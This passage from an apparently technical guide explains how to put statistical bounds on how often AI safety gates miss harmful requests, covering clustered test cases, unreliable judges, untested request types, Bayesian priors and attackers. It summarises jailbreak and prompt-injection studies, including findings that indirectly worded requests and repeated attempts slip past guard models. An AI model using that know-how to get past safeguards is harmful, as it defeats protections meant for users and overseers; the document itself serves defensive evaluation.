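$$U = \bar{Z} + \sqrt{\frac{2V\ln(2/\alpha)}{N}} + \frac{7\ln(2/\alpha)}{3(N-1)}\cdot\frac{1}{1-s}$$

Here Z̄ is the average of the weighted results and V is their variance. If the test finds no misses, both are zero, but the last term remains. When s is one half, that term is about 17/N at 95% confidence, nearly six times the 3/N bound from an ordinary test.

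A better formula could reduce this penalty but not remove it. The gate's misses might all lie outside the targeted conditions, where only the half of the sample drawn from normal operation could reveal them. So after a clean test, no valid bound can be lower than about 6/N unless the tester assumes something about where the misses are. Importance sampling measures the miss rate more precisely when the gate does have misses and the tester has found where they are.

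Even then, importance sampling gives a tighter bound only when the test has many cases. For the gate that misses coded requests, a typical test of 100,000 cases would give an upper bound of 0.070% with importance sampling and 0.063% without it. With a million cases, the bounds would be 0.053% and 0.054%. Dietrich and colleagues report a similarly small gain for a simulated drone that must stay within a range of heights. From a million simulated flights, they got an upper bound of 1.38% with importance sampling and 1.43% with the binomial method, both at a confidence level of 99.9999%. The true failure rate was about 1.37%. Their model of where the drone fails was inaccurate, which reduced the benefit. In a simpler simulation of a car braking behind another, where the failures lay in one small region, the importance-sampling bound approached the true rate much faster than the binomial bound.

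DNV says the guarantee holds only if the simulator or test setup reflects the real system well enough, the statistical conditions behind the bound hold, and the assumed distribution of normal operating conditions is appropriate. The last condition is hard to meet for a safety gate, because the weights depend on how common each kind of harmful request is, and attackers may send more of whatever gets through. If coded requests made up 2% of harmful requests instead of the assumed 1%, the gate's true miss rate would be 0.1%, twice what the weighted test shows.

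## What the test cases must be like for the bound to hold

A test of 300 cases with no misses gives an upper bound of about 1% on the miss rate only if the binomial model describes the test. The cases have to be independent draws from the harmful cases the buyer cares about. The tester also has to notice every miss and keep every case in the count. Real tests often break these conditions, and the true bound can then be ten times as high, or the test may give no bound.

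### Cases made from the same template

Writing 300 harmful requests by hand is slow, so testers often write a few templates and fill in different details, or have a language model rephrase them. Suppose 300 cases come from 30 templates with ten variants each. If the gate's decision depends only on the template, all ten variants get the same result. The test then contains only 30 separate results, and a test with no misses gives a bound of 9.5% instead of 1%.

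Variants usually agree more often than unrelated cases do, but not always. Statisticians measure this with the intra-cluster correlation, ρ. It is 0 if variants of one template are no more alike than cases from different templates, and 1 if they always share a verdict. With m variants per template, the test loses information by a factor called the design effect:

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

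Dividing n by the design effect gives the effective number of cases. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 3.7, so 300 cases count as about 81, and a test with no misses gives an upper bound of 3.6% on the miss rate.

| ρ | Effective cases out of 300 | 95% bound after a clean test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 0.99% |
| 0.1 | 158 | 1.9% |
| 0.3 | 81 | 3.6% |
| 0.5 | 55 | 5.3% |
| 1 | 30 | 9.5% |

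Even a weak correlation greatly reduces the effective sample size when each template has many variants. Kaur calculates that with 25 variants per template and a ρ of 0.1, the effective sample size is about 29% of the number of test cases. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people, put 120 prompts to four models five times each. The correlation within prompts was 0.258, so the 2,400 answers were equivalent to 407 independent ones. If a gate test had the same structure and no misses, its upper bound would be 0.73%, compared with 0.12% for 2,400 independent cases.

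Adding more variants of each template soon does little to lower the bound, because a template can never count as more than 1/ρ independent cases, where ρ is the correlation between outcomes on variants of the same template. With ρ = 0.3 that limit is about 3.3, so 30 templates are worth at most 100 independent cases, and the bound can't fall below about 3% however many variants the tester generates.

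These figures are approximate because the design effect describes how much an average varies, and Kaur calls using it in a binomial formula a first-order heuristic. For 30 templates with ten variants each and ρ = 0.3, calculating the chance of a clean test directly gives a bound between 1.4% and 3.1%. The higher figure applies if all the misses are in a few templates and the gate misses about a third of the variants in each. The 3.6% is somewhat too high here, which is the safer direction.

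The larger difficulty is estimating ρ. A test with no misses can't be used for this, because the result is 300 stops whether or not the variants behave alike. The tester could estimate ρ from an earlier test with misses, but *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) cites simulations of medical trials in which pilot studies were usually too small to estimate it well. It adds that the standard corrections for clustered data understate the uncertainty when there are few clusters, and that test sets for language models often draw on only two to ten sources.

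The tester can avoid ρ by counting templates. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) gives two exact ways to do this for tests that expand each sampled item into a cluster of variants. The tester can count a cluster as a miss if any of its variants gets through, or draw one variant at random from each cluster and ignore the rest. In both cases n is the number of clusters. The first way also bounds the ordinary miss rate, because a gate is at least as likely to miss one or more of ten variants as to miss any particular one. Either way, if there are no misses, 30 templates give a bound of 9.5%, while 300 templates with one variant each give 1%. A tester with time for more work would therefore do better to write more templates.

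The misses and the cases also have to be in the same units. Kaur describes a test that Anthropic reported for Claude 2, an older model, in which 4 of 328 prompts led to a harmful response. The testers sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the 4 is a count of prompts. With 328 as the number of cases, the 95% upper bound is about 2.8%. Using 1,640 would give 0.56%, which is not a valid bound on the rate per prompt or per response.

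### Judges that overlook misses

If a harmful request was prepared in advance, the test records show whether the gate stopped it. But some cases arise during the test, such as when a model writes an answer and the gate passes it. A person or another language model must then judge whether the answer was harmful, and either can overlook a miss.

If the judge recognises a true miss with probability s, the test records misses at a rate of s × p, where p is the true miss rate. The Clopper-Pearson bound U then applies to that lower rate, so the bound on the miss rate itself is

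$$p \le \frac{U}{s}$$

With 0 recorded misses in 300 test cases, the bound rises from 0.99% to 1.24% if s = 0.8, and to 5% if s = 0.2.

The tester also has to estimate s, by showing the judge known misses. Suppose the judge recognises 40 of 50. To have 95% confidence in the final bound, the tester can split α equally between the two measurements, 2.5% each. The upper bound from the 300 clean cases is then 1.22%, the lower bound on s is 66%, and the bound on the miss rate is 1.84%. If the judge instead recognised 400 of 500 known misses, the bound on the miss rate would fall to 1.60%.

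This correction assumes that the judge recognises this gate's misses as well as it recognised the known ones. That is doubtful when the gate and the judge are both language models, since a harmful answer worded so that the gate overlooks it may get past the judge too. Adding judges helps less than one would expect. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested a panel of nine language models from seven model families on 1,000 language-inference questions, and the judges' errors overlapped so much that the panel was worth about two independent votes. According to the paper, this estimate is specific to those judges and that dataset.

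Asking one judge repeatedly helps even less. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings of an item by the same model carried as much information as 1.1 to 1.8 independent ratings. For the most correlated model, increasing the ratings from ten to twenty raised the effective number of independent ratings from 1.116 to 1.123.

The choice of judge can matter far more than the sample size. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tried eight kinds of jailbreak on three small open models, using 50 harmful requests, and scored the answers with three judges. For attacks that use languages with little training data, a keyword check counted 144 of 150 cases as successes (96.0%), a trained classifier counted 94 (62.7%), and a language model with written scoring instructions counted 4 (2.7%). With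 150 independent cases, chance would move a rate by about 8 percentage points either way, but changing the judge moved it by 93.

The keyword check counts an answer as a success if it contains none of a list of refusal phrases. Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 final answers that the classifier's scorer had selected for one model, and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Those answers contain no refusal, but they give no help either. The language model is not always the strictest judge. For another kind of attack, it counted 56 successes in 150, while the classifier counted none. Nguyen and colleagues did not check any of the judges against independent labels, so we can't tell from their study which is right. These disagreements show that a miss count means little unless the tester also reports which judge decided what was a miss and how well that judge performs.

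Labels can also be wrong before the test begins. Suppose 30 of the 300 cases labeled harmful are actually harmless. If the gate stops all 300, those 30 are false alarms, and the test shows no misses in 270 harmful cases, which raises the bound only from 0.99% to 1.10%. If the gate lets the harmless cases through, they are counted as misses and the bound comes out too high.

### Cases that drop out of the count

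Sometimes a gate crashes, times out or returns output that the testing software can't read. Suppose this happens on 30 of 300 harmful cases and the gate stops the other 270. Leaving out the 30 gives an upper bound of 1.1%, while counting them all as misses gives about 13%. Each of these cases should count as a stop if the buyer's system blocks the request when the gate gives no verdict, and as a miss if the system lets the request through.

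The difference can be just as large in practice. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten publicly available gates, all language models trained to label requests. One from IBM, Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, flagged 49.9% of harmful prompts and passed 12.5%. The other 37.6% were presumably prompts for which the software found no readable verdict. The observed miss rate is 12.5% if a buyer's system blocks those prompts and 50.1% if it passes them. Young also found that this model and one other sometimes answered a harmful request instead of labelling it.

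Bhardwaj and colleagues faced the same problem when they measured the gates in *Bounded Loops*. Their catalogue has 69 tasks for AI agents, such as fixing a bug or completing a privacy policy, each with a gate that decides whether the work is done. They took finished work that a gate had accepted, damaged it, and checked whether the gate still accepted it. Simple programs made 233 altered versions for 57 tasks, 171 with damage that the gate should catch and 62 with harmless changes for measuring false alarms. AI models that knew the purpose of a task, but had not seen the gate's code, wrote another 38 damaged versions for ten tasks.

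At first the testing software could run only one type of gate, and it skipped 23 of the 57 tasks without recording an error. After Bhardwaj and colleagues fixed that, 84 of the 233 altered versions produced a message that the gate could not run. In all 84, the gate had received an empty or malformed file, which it should have rejected, but it reported a fault in itself instead. The count excluded these hard cases, so the miss rate looked perfect even though seven tasks had no verdicts at all.

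Once every version had a verdict and the known defects were repaired, the gates accepted none of the 171 damaged versions and none of the 38.

| Result | Reported Wilson limit | Exact one-sided 95% bound | Bound if each task counts once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 in 171 | 2.2% | 1.74% | 5.1% (57 tasks) |
| 0 in 38 | 9.2% | 7.58% | 25.9% (10 tasks) |

The reported limits are two-sided, but clustering matters more here than the choice of formula. The 171 versions were made by damaging each of 57 tasks in three ways. A gate that catches an empty file will probably also catch a file of blank spaces, so results for the same task are probably not independent.

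### Cases that helped to build the gate

Bhardwaj and colleagues point out another reason why the two zeros in *Bounded Loops* are weak evidence. The altered versions had earlier helped to uncover 47 defects in the gates, and the team repaired the gates until the same versions revealed no more defects. A clean result was then close to certain, regardless of how the gates would handle other kinds of damage.

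To find out, they left the gates unchanged and damaged files in a new way. The old programs had emptied each file or replaced its contents with filler. The new ones kept the structure and removed the substance, for example by deleting the text under a document's headings. The gates accepted 21 of 67 such files. A review found that 7 of the 21 still met the task's requirement, so accepting them was correct. Excluding those 7 left 14 misses in 60 files, or 23.3%, with a 95% upper bound of about 34%, compared with an exact bound of 1.74% from the old damage.

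Three of the 14 misses came from an incomplete repair. The team had previously fixed a gate that accepted headings with nothing beneath them, but did not fix three similar gates. The old test couldn't reveal this because it deleted the headings along with the content beneath them.

In a test for a buyer, a review like the one that removed the seven files can lower the observed miss rate but never raise it if the tester re-examines only the apparent misses. The tester should apply the same rule to the cases that the gate stopped, since some of those may not belong in the test either.

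Tuning a threshold on the test cases is a milder form of the same problem, and one version of it does no harm. Suppose a classifier gives each request a score, and the tester sets the threshold just low enough to stop all 300 harmful test cases. This guarantees zero misses on the test, but the 0.99% bound still holds with 95% confidence, because the chance that a new harmful request scores below the lowest of 300 earlier ones follows the same beta distribution that gives the Clopper-Pearson bound. This works only if the tester fixes the number of misses in advance and adjusts nothing except that one threshold.

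Testers usually try several thresholds. They also rewrite a judge model's instructions, add rules, or try another classifier. Each attempt is in effect another gate, so a tester who keeps the best one, like a buyer choosing among sellers, needs new test cases or a Bonferroni correction for the bound to hold.

The bound also stops being valid if the gate later changes, even if the change looks trivial. Young ran five of the gates with seven instruction templates, without changing the models. Accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 69.3% depending on the template for ShieldGemma-2B, a small gate from Google, but stayed within one percentage point for Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B. A buyer can't know beforehand how much a gate's accuracy depends on its instructions, so the test report should record the model version, the instructions and the threshold, and a change in any of them calls for a new test.

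### Harmful cases that the test did not include

The bound applies to cases drawn in the same way as the test cases. Suppose a share v of the harmful requests that the buyer will actually face is of a kind the test did not contain. The gate might miss all of them, so without further assumptions the bound becomes

$$(1-v)\,U + v$$

After a test of 300 cases with no misses, the upper bound on the miss rate is 2.0% if the kinds of requests left out of the test make up 1% of future harmful requests, and 10.9% if they make up 10%. Adding more cases of the kinds already tested would lower U, the bound for those kinds, but would not change v, the share of future harmful requests that the test doesn't cover.

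In Young's study, the gates did much worse on unfamiliar prompts. The test had 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 that Young wrote for the study, many of which present a harmful request as business or research. The table shows accuracy, the share of all prompts that a gate labelled correctly.

| Gate | Public prompts | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% |
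| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% |

Accuracy also counts harmless prompts, but only ten of the new prompts were harmless, so Qwen3Guard failed to stop between 64% and 71% of the harmful new prompts, depending on how it did on those ten. A 95% upper bound on its error rate, calculated from the public prompts, would have been about 10.4%, but its observed error rate on the new prompts was 66.2%. The bound would have failed despite the large public sample because the new prompts were not drawn from the same population.

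Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest drop, 6.5 percentage points, and Young recommends judging gates by how well they generalise in this sense. A small drop isn't enough by itself, since this gate flagged only half of the harmful prompts overall.

Young suspects that some gates had seen the public prompts in training, but says that the study can't prove it. The new prompts may also have been harder. Young wrote them in styles expected to succeed, so the 33.8% isn't an estimate of accuracy on real traffic. Either way, a clean test on a public collection gives a buyer no bound for requests that someone writes next year. It is safer to have people who haven't worked on the gate write the cases, and to keep those cases from the seller until the test.

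### Requests that the model would refuse anyway

Many language models refuse harmful requests without a gate. If the test consists mostly of requests that the model would refuse, the gate's measured miss rate is a poor guide to its miss rate on the requests that the model would not refuse, which are the ones for which the buyer needs the gate. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, measured the difference.

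Karne took 647 harmful requests from three public collections and wrote three versions of each, from blunt to indirect, with the same aim. Karne sent every version eight times to Gemma-4-31B-IT, an open model from Google, and counted a request as answered if the model complied at least once. The model answered 12 of the blunt requests and 340 of the indirect ones. It refused 344 requests in their blunt form but answered them in a softer one. For 297 of those, two separate graders both judged at least one answer harmful as a reply to the original request. This is evidence against the objection that an indirect request is a milder one, which the model may rightly answer.

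Karne then ran the same requests through several gates, each with its threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary harmless chats. The table gives the miss rates of four gates that read only the text of the request.

| Gate | Blunt, all 647 | Indirect, model refuses | Indirect, model answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 6% | 74% | 96% |
| Qwen3Guard | 1% | 45% | 74% |
| WildGuard | 1% | 37% | 53% |
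| gpt-oss-safeguard | 24% | 37% | 45% |

Every gate missed more of the indirect requests, and missed the most among those the model would answer. Three monitors that read the model's internal activations instead of the text missed 76% to 79% of the indirect requests that the model answered, which was no better than most of the text gates.

Karne argues that the gates and the model make the same mistake because both treat blunt wording as a sign of harm. To test this, Karne left the text of indirect requests unchanged but shifted Qwen3Guard's internal activations by the average difference between indirect and blunt versions. The gate had flagged 26% of the indirect requests that the model answers, and after the shift it flagged all of them. The experiment covers only one gate and one type of intervention, and Karne presents the result as consistent with the explanation, not as proof.

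Suppose a gate stops all 647 blunt requests, but the model would have answered only 12 of them without the gate. The 95% upper bound on the gate's miss rate over all 647 requests is 0.46%. If the buyer cares about harm that the gate alone can prevent, n is 12 and the bound is 22%.

The miss rate over all harmful requests can also be useful because it depends only on the gate, so it still applies if the buyer changes models, whereas the miss rate over answered requests has to be measured again for each model. A buyer can ask for both, with a separate n for each. Karne's requests were all single messages in English. The main results use one model, although Karne found the same pattern with a second.

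If a buyer adds a second gate, the combined gate needs to be tested itself, because multiplying the two miss rates assumes that the gates' failures are unrelated. In Karne's data, 15 of 21 pairs of monitors missed the same requests more often than they would have if that were true.

### Attackers who choose their inputs

Testing on a random sample of requests estimates the gate's average miss rate over the population sampled, which is informative if future requests arrive in the same mix. An attacker has no reason to keep to that mix. Suppose a gate misses only 0.1% of harmful requests and its test finds no misses. An attacker who discovers one request that gets through can send it every day, and the gate may then miss all of that attacker's requests. The bound still holds for the population the tester sampled, but the traffic no longer resembles that population.

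A longer test doesn't make the bound hold against an attacker. A test of 30,000 cases with no misses gives a bound of 0.01%, which still allows the gate to miss one in 10,000 harmful requests. An attacker needs only one of those misses and can search for it systematically instead of drawing requests at random.

The tester can hire people to attack the gate, which comes closer to the real threat, but each attacker then counts as one case, however many requests they send. If 20 independent attackers each spend a day on the gate and all fail, the 95% upper bound on the share of such attackers who would succeed in a day is 14%. This bound does not apply to attackers who are more skilled or have more time.

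Attackers can also change their behaviour in response to the test. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) analyses an adversary who attacks only after a system has passed its assessment. The assessment results are exactly what they would be without an adversary, so no analysis of them can reveal one. A stricter statistical test can't help, and neither can postponing the approval if a period of unobserved use still follows it. Singh shows that the expected number of extra failures grows in proportion to the length of that period.

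The 95% guarantee still holds here, because it concerns behaviour during the assessment. To limit harm afterwards, someone has to keep observing the system and be able to withdraw approval. In an experiment with tool-using agents, Singh tested such monitoring against an adversary who could see its rules and current state. Security violations fell from 12.00 to 3.81 per 24 task opportunities, but the agents also carried out fewer tasks because the monitor sometimes withdrew permission.

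### Looking for misses in live traffic

Once a gate is in use, the buyer can sample real traffic, which removes the doubt about whether the test cases resemble it. The traffic the gate stopped is the easiest to review, since there is less of it and it is already logged, but it contains none of the misses, because the gate let those through.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that no method can avoid this problem. They study filters that select documents for people to review, where later stages never see the documents left out. For a gate, the stopped requests correspond to the selected documents. Their proof compares two possible worlds with identical stopped requests. In one, everything that got through was harmless, and in the other, all of it was harmful. A reviewer who reads only stopped requests sees the same evidence in both worlds, so any valid upper bound has to allow for the second.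 This holds even with unlimited unlabelled traffic.

The buyer therefore has to draw a random sample of the requests that got through and have someone check whether each one was harmful. Suppose a gate handles a million requests in a month, stops 20,000 and lets through 980,000. Reviewers check 3,000 of those that got through and find nothing harmful. The upper bound on the harmful share of that traffic is 0.1%, or about 980 requests.

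That bounds the number of misses, but the miss rate also depends on how many harmful requests the gate stopped. Suppose reviewers read all 20,000 stopped requests and find that 5,000 were harmful. The bound on the miss rate is then 980 out of 5,980, or about 16%. (If they read only a sample of the stopped requests, they would need a lower confidence bound on the number that were harmful, and α would have to cover both bounds.) Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari similarly warn that if 1% of all items are relevant and an audit shows that the relevant items the filter missed make up at most 0.5% of all items, the filter may still have missed half of the relevant items.

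Lowering the bound this way takes a large sample because misses are rare in ordinary traffic. To show that the miss rate is at most 1% in this example, the buyer would have to show that there are at most about 50 misses among 980,000 requests. By the rule of three, that takes a sample of nearly 60,000 requests with no misses, compared with 299 cases in a test made up entirely of harmful ones. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that any valid audit needs a sample of this order of magnitude, even if the auditor can choose each item based on the earlier ones and label all the stopped items as well.

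A second classifier can search the let-through traffic for suspicious requests much faster than people can, and each miss it finds helps whoever repairs the gate. But if it finds none, the buyer still has no bound on the requests that both classifiers overlook. Only the random sample provides that bound, which also depends on the reviewers' accuracy. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari assume perfect labels for their main results and extend the bound on misses to imperfect labels when a lower limit on the reviewers' sensitivity is known. If reviewers recognise only 80% of harmful requests, the bound rises from 980 possible misses to about 1,220.

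## From the bound to a purchase decision

The expected number of misses is a gate's miss rate multiplied by the number of harmful cases it faces. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, uses the same reasoning to estimate from a language model's test results how many failures to expect in use. Suppose the company with the e-mail agent expects 10,000 harmful requests a year. After a test of 300 cases with no misses, the upper bound on the miss rate is 0.99%, so the upper bound on expected misses is about 99 a year.

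The 99 is a limit on the average number of misses. For the actual number in the next 10,000 cases, the forecasting method from the section on the rule of three gives a 95% limit of 100. The two limits are close because, with so many cases, uncertainty about the miss rate matters far more than chance variation within the year.

A buyer can also start from the harm it can tolerate and work out how large the test must be. If the company can tolerate ten misses a year, the miss rate can be at most 0.1%, and showing that takes 2,995 test cases without a miss. If even one miss would be a disaster and the company wants at most a 5% chance of any in a year, the miss rate has to be about 0.0005% or lower. Showing that would take roughly 584,000 cases without a miss, so the company should probably keep the payroll file away from the agent instead.

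The figure of 10,000 harmful requests is also an estimate. A company that counts only the harmful requests its old gate stopped leaves out the ones that got through, and the actual number may grow once attackers take an interest. If that number doubles, the limit on expected misses doubles too.

### How a cautious number can backfire

Winkler and colleagues object to using a 95% bound in later calculations. For the newborn with a positive screening test, using a high false-positive rate to be cautious about the test lowered the estimated chance that she was ill. Being cautious about her illness would have required a low false-positive rate.

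A company can make a bad purchase if it treats the upper bound as the expected number of misses. Suppose its current gate missed none of 300 test cases, and a seller offers a replacement that missed 20 of 10,000. The replacement would let through about 20 requests a year and costs $40,000 a year more. A miss costs the company $1,000 on average. If the company uses the bound of 99 misses a year for its current gate, the replacement appears to prevent 79 misses and save $79,000, so it looks worth buying. But 99 is the most that the evidence allows at 95% confidence, not the number to expect. If the current gate really lets through 33 requests a year, the replacement saves only $13,000, which is less than its added price.

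Winkler and colleagues recommend using everything known about the rate and reporting the full range of uncertainty, which requires Bayesian statistics. The buyer starts with a prior distribution for the miss rate and updates it with the test result to get a posterior distribution. The beta distribution makes this easy. With a prior of Beta(a, b) and x misses in n cases, the posterior is Beta(a + x, b + n − x), and its mean is

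$$\frac{a+x}{a+b+n}$$

The prior therefore works like an earlier test with a misses in a + b cases. The posterior mean is the probability that the gate will miss the next harmful case, so multiplying it by 10,000 gives the expected number of misses in that many harmful cases.

People who want a neutral prior often choose the uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), which gives equal weight to all miss rates from 0 to 100%. After a test with no misses, its posterior mean is 1/(n + 2), and the miss rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/(n+1)) with 95% probability. That limit is almost identical to the Clopper-Pearson bound. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), is also common and gives more weight to rates near 0 and 100%. After the same test, its posterior mean is 0.5/(n + 1) and its 95% limit is about 1.92/n.

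At n = 300, the uniform prior implies about 33 expected misses a year and the Jeffreys prior about 17, or a third and a sixth of what the bound allows. Unlike a single bound, the full posterior also gives the chance that the company has no misses in the year, which is about 3% under the uniform prior and 17% under the Jeffreys prior.

### The prior drives the answer

The two "neutral" priors give estimates that differ by a factor of two, and the test can't show which prior is right. After a clean test the posterior mean is a/(a + b + n), so halving a roughly halves the estimate however long the test was. Winkler and colleagues make the same point using 167 patients who had no serious reaction to a new contrast agent. Their 95% limits range from almost zero to 1.8%, depending on which symmetric prior they use.

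Winkler and colleagues conclude that nobody should treat these priors as neutral. The uniform and Jeffreys priors both put half their probability on rates above 50%, which is absurd for a contrast agent and pessimistic for most gates offered for sale. They recommend choosing a prior that reflects real knowledge. For the new agent, they set the prior mean at the old agent's risk of 0.15%, with a 95% chance that the risk was below 0.75%. After the 167 patients, the mean was 0.022% and the 95% limit was 0.11%, compared with a limit of 1.8% from the rule of three.

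This example also shows that a prior can contain assumptions that are easy to miss. The 167 patients are weak evidence about the new agent, yet including them cuts the estimated risk to a seventh of its earlier value. The fitted beta distribution has an a of only 0.042, which puts about two-thirds of the prior probability on risks below one in a million. Few doctors who agreed with the mean and the 95% limit would have realised that they were also agreeing to this.

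A buyer and a seller may have good reasons for different priors. Suppose the seller's earlier gates missed about one case in 1,000, so the seller proposes Beta(1, 999). The buyer has read published tests in which gates missed far more often, and prefers Beta(2, 18), which has a mean of 10%. The table shows what each prior implies after the same test of 300 cases with no misses.

| Prior | Expected misses in 10,000 | Misses at the 95% limit |
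|---|---|---|
| Seller, Beta(1, 999) | 8 | 23 |
| Jeffreys, Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 17 | 64 |
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 33 | 99 |
| Buyer, Beta(2, 18) | 63 | 148 |

The buyer's expected number of misses is eight times the seller's. More data would narrow the gap, and misses would narrow it more than clean cases. According to the abstract of *Zero failure data* (Atwood and Vaurio, 2014), even a few failures make the conclusions much less sensitive to the details of the prior. If the gate had missed 6 of 300, the uniform and Jeffreys priors would imply 232 and 216 misses a year, a difference of 7%. But the seller's prior carries the weight of 1,000 cases, so it would still imply only 54 misses a year, compared with 250 for the buyer's.

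The expected number of misses can depend even on how a buyer groups the cases. Suppose a gate misses nothing in a test of 3,000 cases, 300 for each of ten kinds of attack that are equally common in use. A uniform prior on the overall miss rate gives about 3.3 expected misses in 10,000 cases. A separate uniform prior for each kind gives about 3.3 per kind, or 33 in total, because ten such priors together make it nearly certain, before any testing, that the average miss rate is high. A single 95% bound computed from all 3,000 cases allows about 10 expected misses however they are grouped.

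When experts disagree, Smith, Winkler and Fryback (2000), in *The First Positive*, suggest either combining their priors or doing the calculation with each prior and reporting all the results. If every prior leads to the same action, nobody needs to settle the disagreement. They tried the second approach with the newborn, Casey. Their main prior had a mean false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, which the 13,000 negative results lowered to 1 in 14,000. A more confident prior with the same mean gave 1 in 2,300, and a more optimistic one gave 1 in 30,000. The probability that she was ill then ranges from about 1% to 11%, and all of these figures would call for a follow-up test. She had one, and it showed that she was healthy.

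Smith and colleagues also advise eliciting the prior before the trial, from the people who know the test best, and allowing for human error. For a very accurate test, a mislabelled sample may be a more likely cause of failure than the chemistry. The advice also applies to gates, because a prior based on a classifier's record leaves out the chance that an engineer connects the classifier to the wrong input.

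### Which number to use for which question

The confidence bound is the right choice for an acceptance limit in a contract. The buyer and seller can both calculate it from x, n and α without agreeing on which miss rates were plausible beforehand, and the seller can't lower it by choosing a favourable prior. With a 95% bound, a gate whose miss rate is at the tolerated limit has at most a 5% chance of passing. Bayesian limits don't always keep that chance at or below 5%. The 95% Jeffreys limit after no misses in 300 cases is 0.64%, but a gate with that miss rate has a 15% chance of passing the same test without a miss.

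If every miss costs about the same, the expected loss is the number of harmful cases times the posterior mean of the miss rate times the cost of a miss, and the rest of the posterior distribution doesn't matter. It does matter if costs rise steeply with the number of misses, for example because the company's insurance covers only the first 50.

A choice between two gates can depend on the prior. In an earlier example, a small company's gate missed none of 30 cases and a larger rival's gate missed 40 of 2,000. Under the uniform prior, the small company's gate has 313 expected misses in 10,000 and the rival's has 205. Under the Jeffreys prior, the figures are 161 and 202, which reverses the order. A buyer in this position should test the small company's gate on more cases. If it misses only 0.1%, choosing it avoids about 190 misses a year, which saves $190,000 at $1,000 per miss. Testing another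 270 cases at $20 each would cost $5,400, which is worth paying even if there is only a one-in-ten chance that the gate is that good. If a miss cost $10, the buyer would save at most about $1,900 a year, less than the cost of the extra testing.

A buyer who finds whole distributions hard to think about can compare just two candidate miss rates, as Kaur does. The odds that the gate has the higher rate, after the test, are the odds beforehand multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which for a clean test is

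$$\left(\frac{1-p_{\text{high}}}{1-p_{\text{low}}}\right)^{n}$$

When the two rates are 1% and 0.1%, a clean test of 300 cases gives a likelihood ratio of 0.066. A buyer who started with even odds would then put the chance of the 1% rate at 6%, and one who started at nine to one in favour of the 1% rate would put it at 37%. For rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, Kaur finds that 520 clean cases give a ratio of 0.77, so a buyer who started with a 50% chance of the 0.1% rate would still put it at 44%. A clean test of that size should hardly affect a purchase that depends on telling those two rates apart.

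### Attackers who try again

So far each harmful request has been a single attempt. An attacker whom the gate stops can try again, and if each attempt succeeds with probability p independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^K$$

A miss rate of 1% per attempt gives a 63% chance of at least one miss in 100 attempts. Nguyen and colleagues give 60% for 90 attempts and 98% for 400, and point out that the rate per attempt is the same in both cases. To keep the chance of success in 100 attempts below 1%, the miss rate per attempt has to be about 0.01% or lower. By this formula, a test with no misses would need about 29,800 cases to show a rate that low.

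Independence is a strong assumption here, and measured success rates tend to be lower than the formula predicts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test by the security firm Gray Swan in which strong attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within a hundred. With independent attempts, the last two rates would have been 38% and 99%. For newer models, the measured rates are also lower than predicted, but by less. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives success rates for Claude Opus 4.8 of 0.5% on one attempt and 5.5% within 15, where the formula gives 7.2%. For Claude Opus 5, the rates are 0.2% and 2.0%, and the formula gives about 3% within 15 attempts.

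One likely reason is that requests differ. Suppose a gate always misses the same 1% of harmful requests and always stops the rest. Its average miss rate is 1%, but an attacker who picks one request at random and repeats it 100 times succeeds with probability 1%, not the 63% the formula gives. An attacker who can switch to a new randomly chosen request each time does succeed with probability 63%. So the formula, applied to an average miss rate, overestimates the success of an attacker who repeats one request. It can underestimate the success of one who learns from each refusal, because later attempts may then succeed more often than the first.

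The buyer can avoid the formula by testing what the attacker would do. The tester makes up to 100 attempts at each of 300 requests and counts a request as a miss if any attempt gets through. If there are no misses, the upper bound on the share of requests that would get through within 100 attempts is 0.99%. The attempts on one request don't have to be independent, because n is still 300. The test takes up to 30,000 runs, but a computer can do most of them.

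Long runs of attempts also give the judge more chances to be wrong. Nguyen and colleagues note that the formula applies to false successes too. If a judge wrongly labels 1% of harmless answers as harmful, 100 harmless answers have a 63% chance of producing at least one false success. A person should therefore check each reported success, using the same rule for every gate compared.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how safety evaluations fail, recommends fixing the number of attempts before the test and reporting results for both a single attempt and the whole series, along with the policy on what happens when an attack succeeds early. Many developers don't publish this much. VentureBeat compared documents on prompt injection from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, and only Anthropic's showed how attack success rises with the number of attempts.

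### Attacks that need several steps

Some attacks succeed only if several actions get past the gate in order. An attacker might need the agent to open a folder, read a file, compress it and send it out. The number of attempts such an attack needs depends on what the attacker loses each time the gate stops an action.

Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, work this out for the related problem of whether an AI agent can complete a dangerous task made up of milestones. Their example comes from an evaluation by Phuong and colleagues (2024), in which two of Google's Gemini 1.0 models each attempted a task with four milestones. The testers started the model from a prepared state before each milestone and ran it ten times there, and all 40 runs failed.

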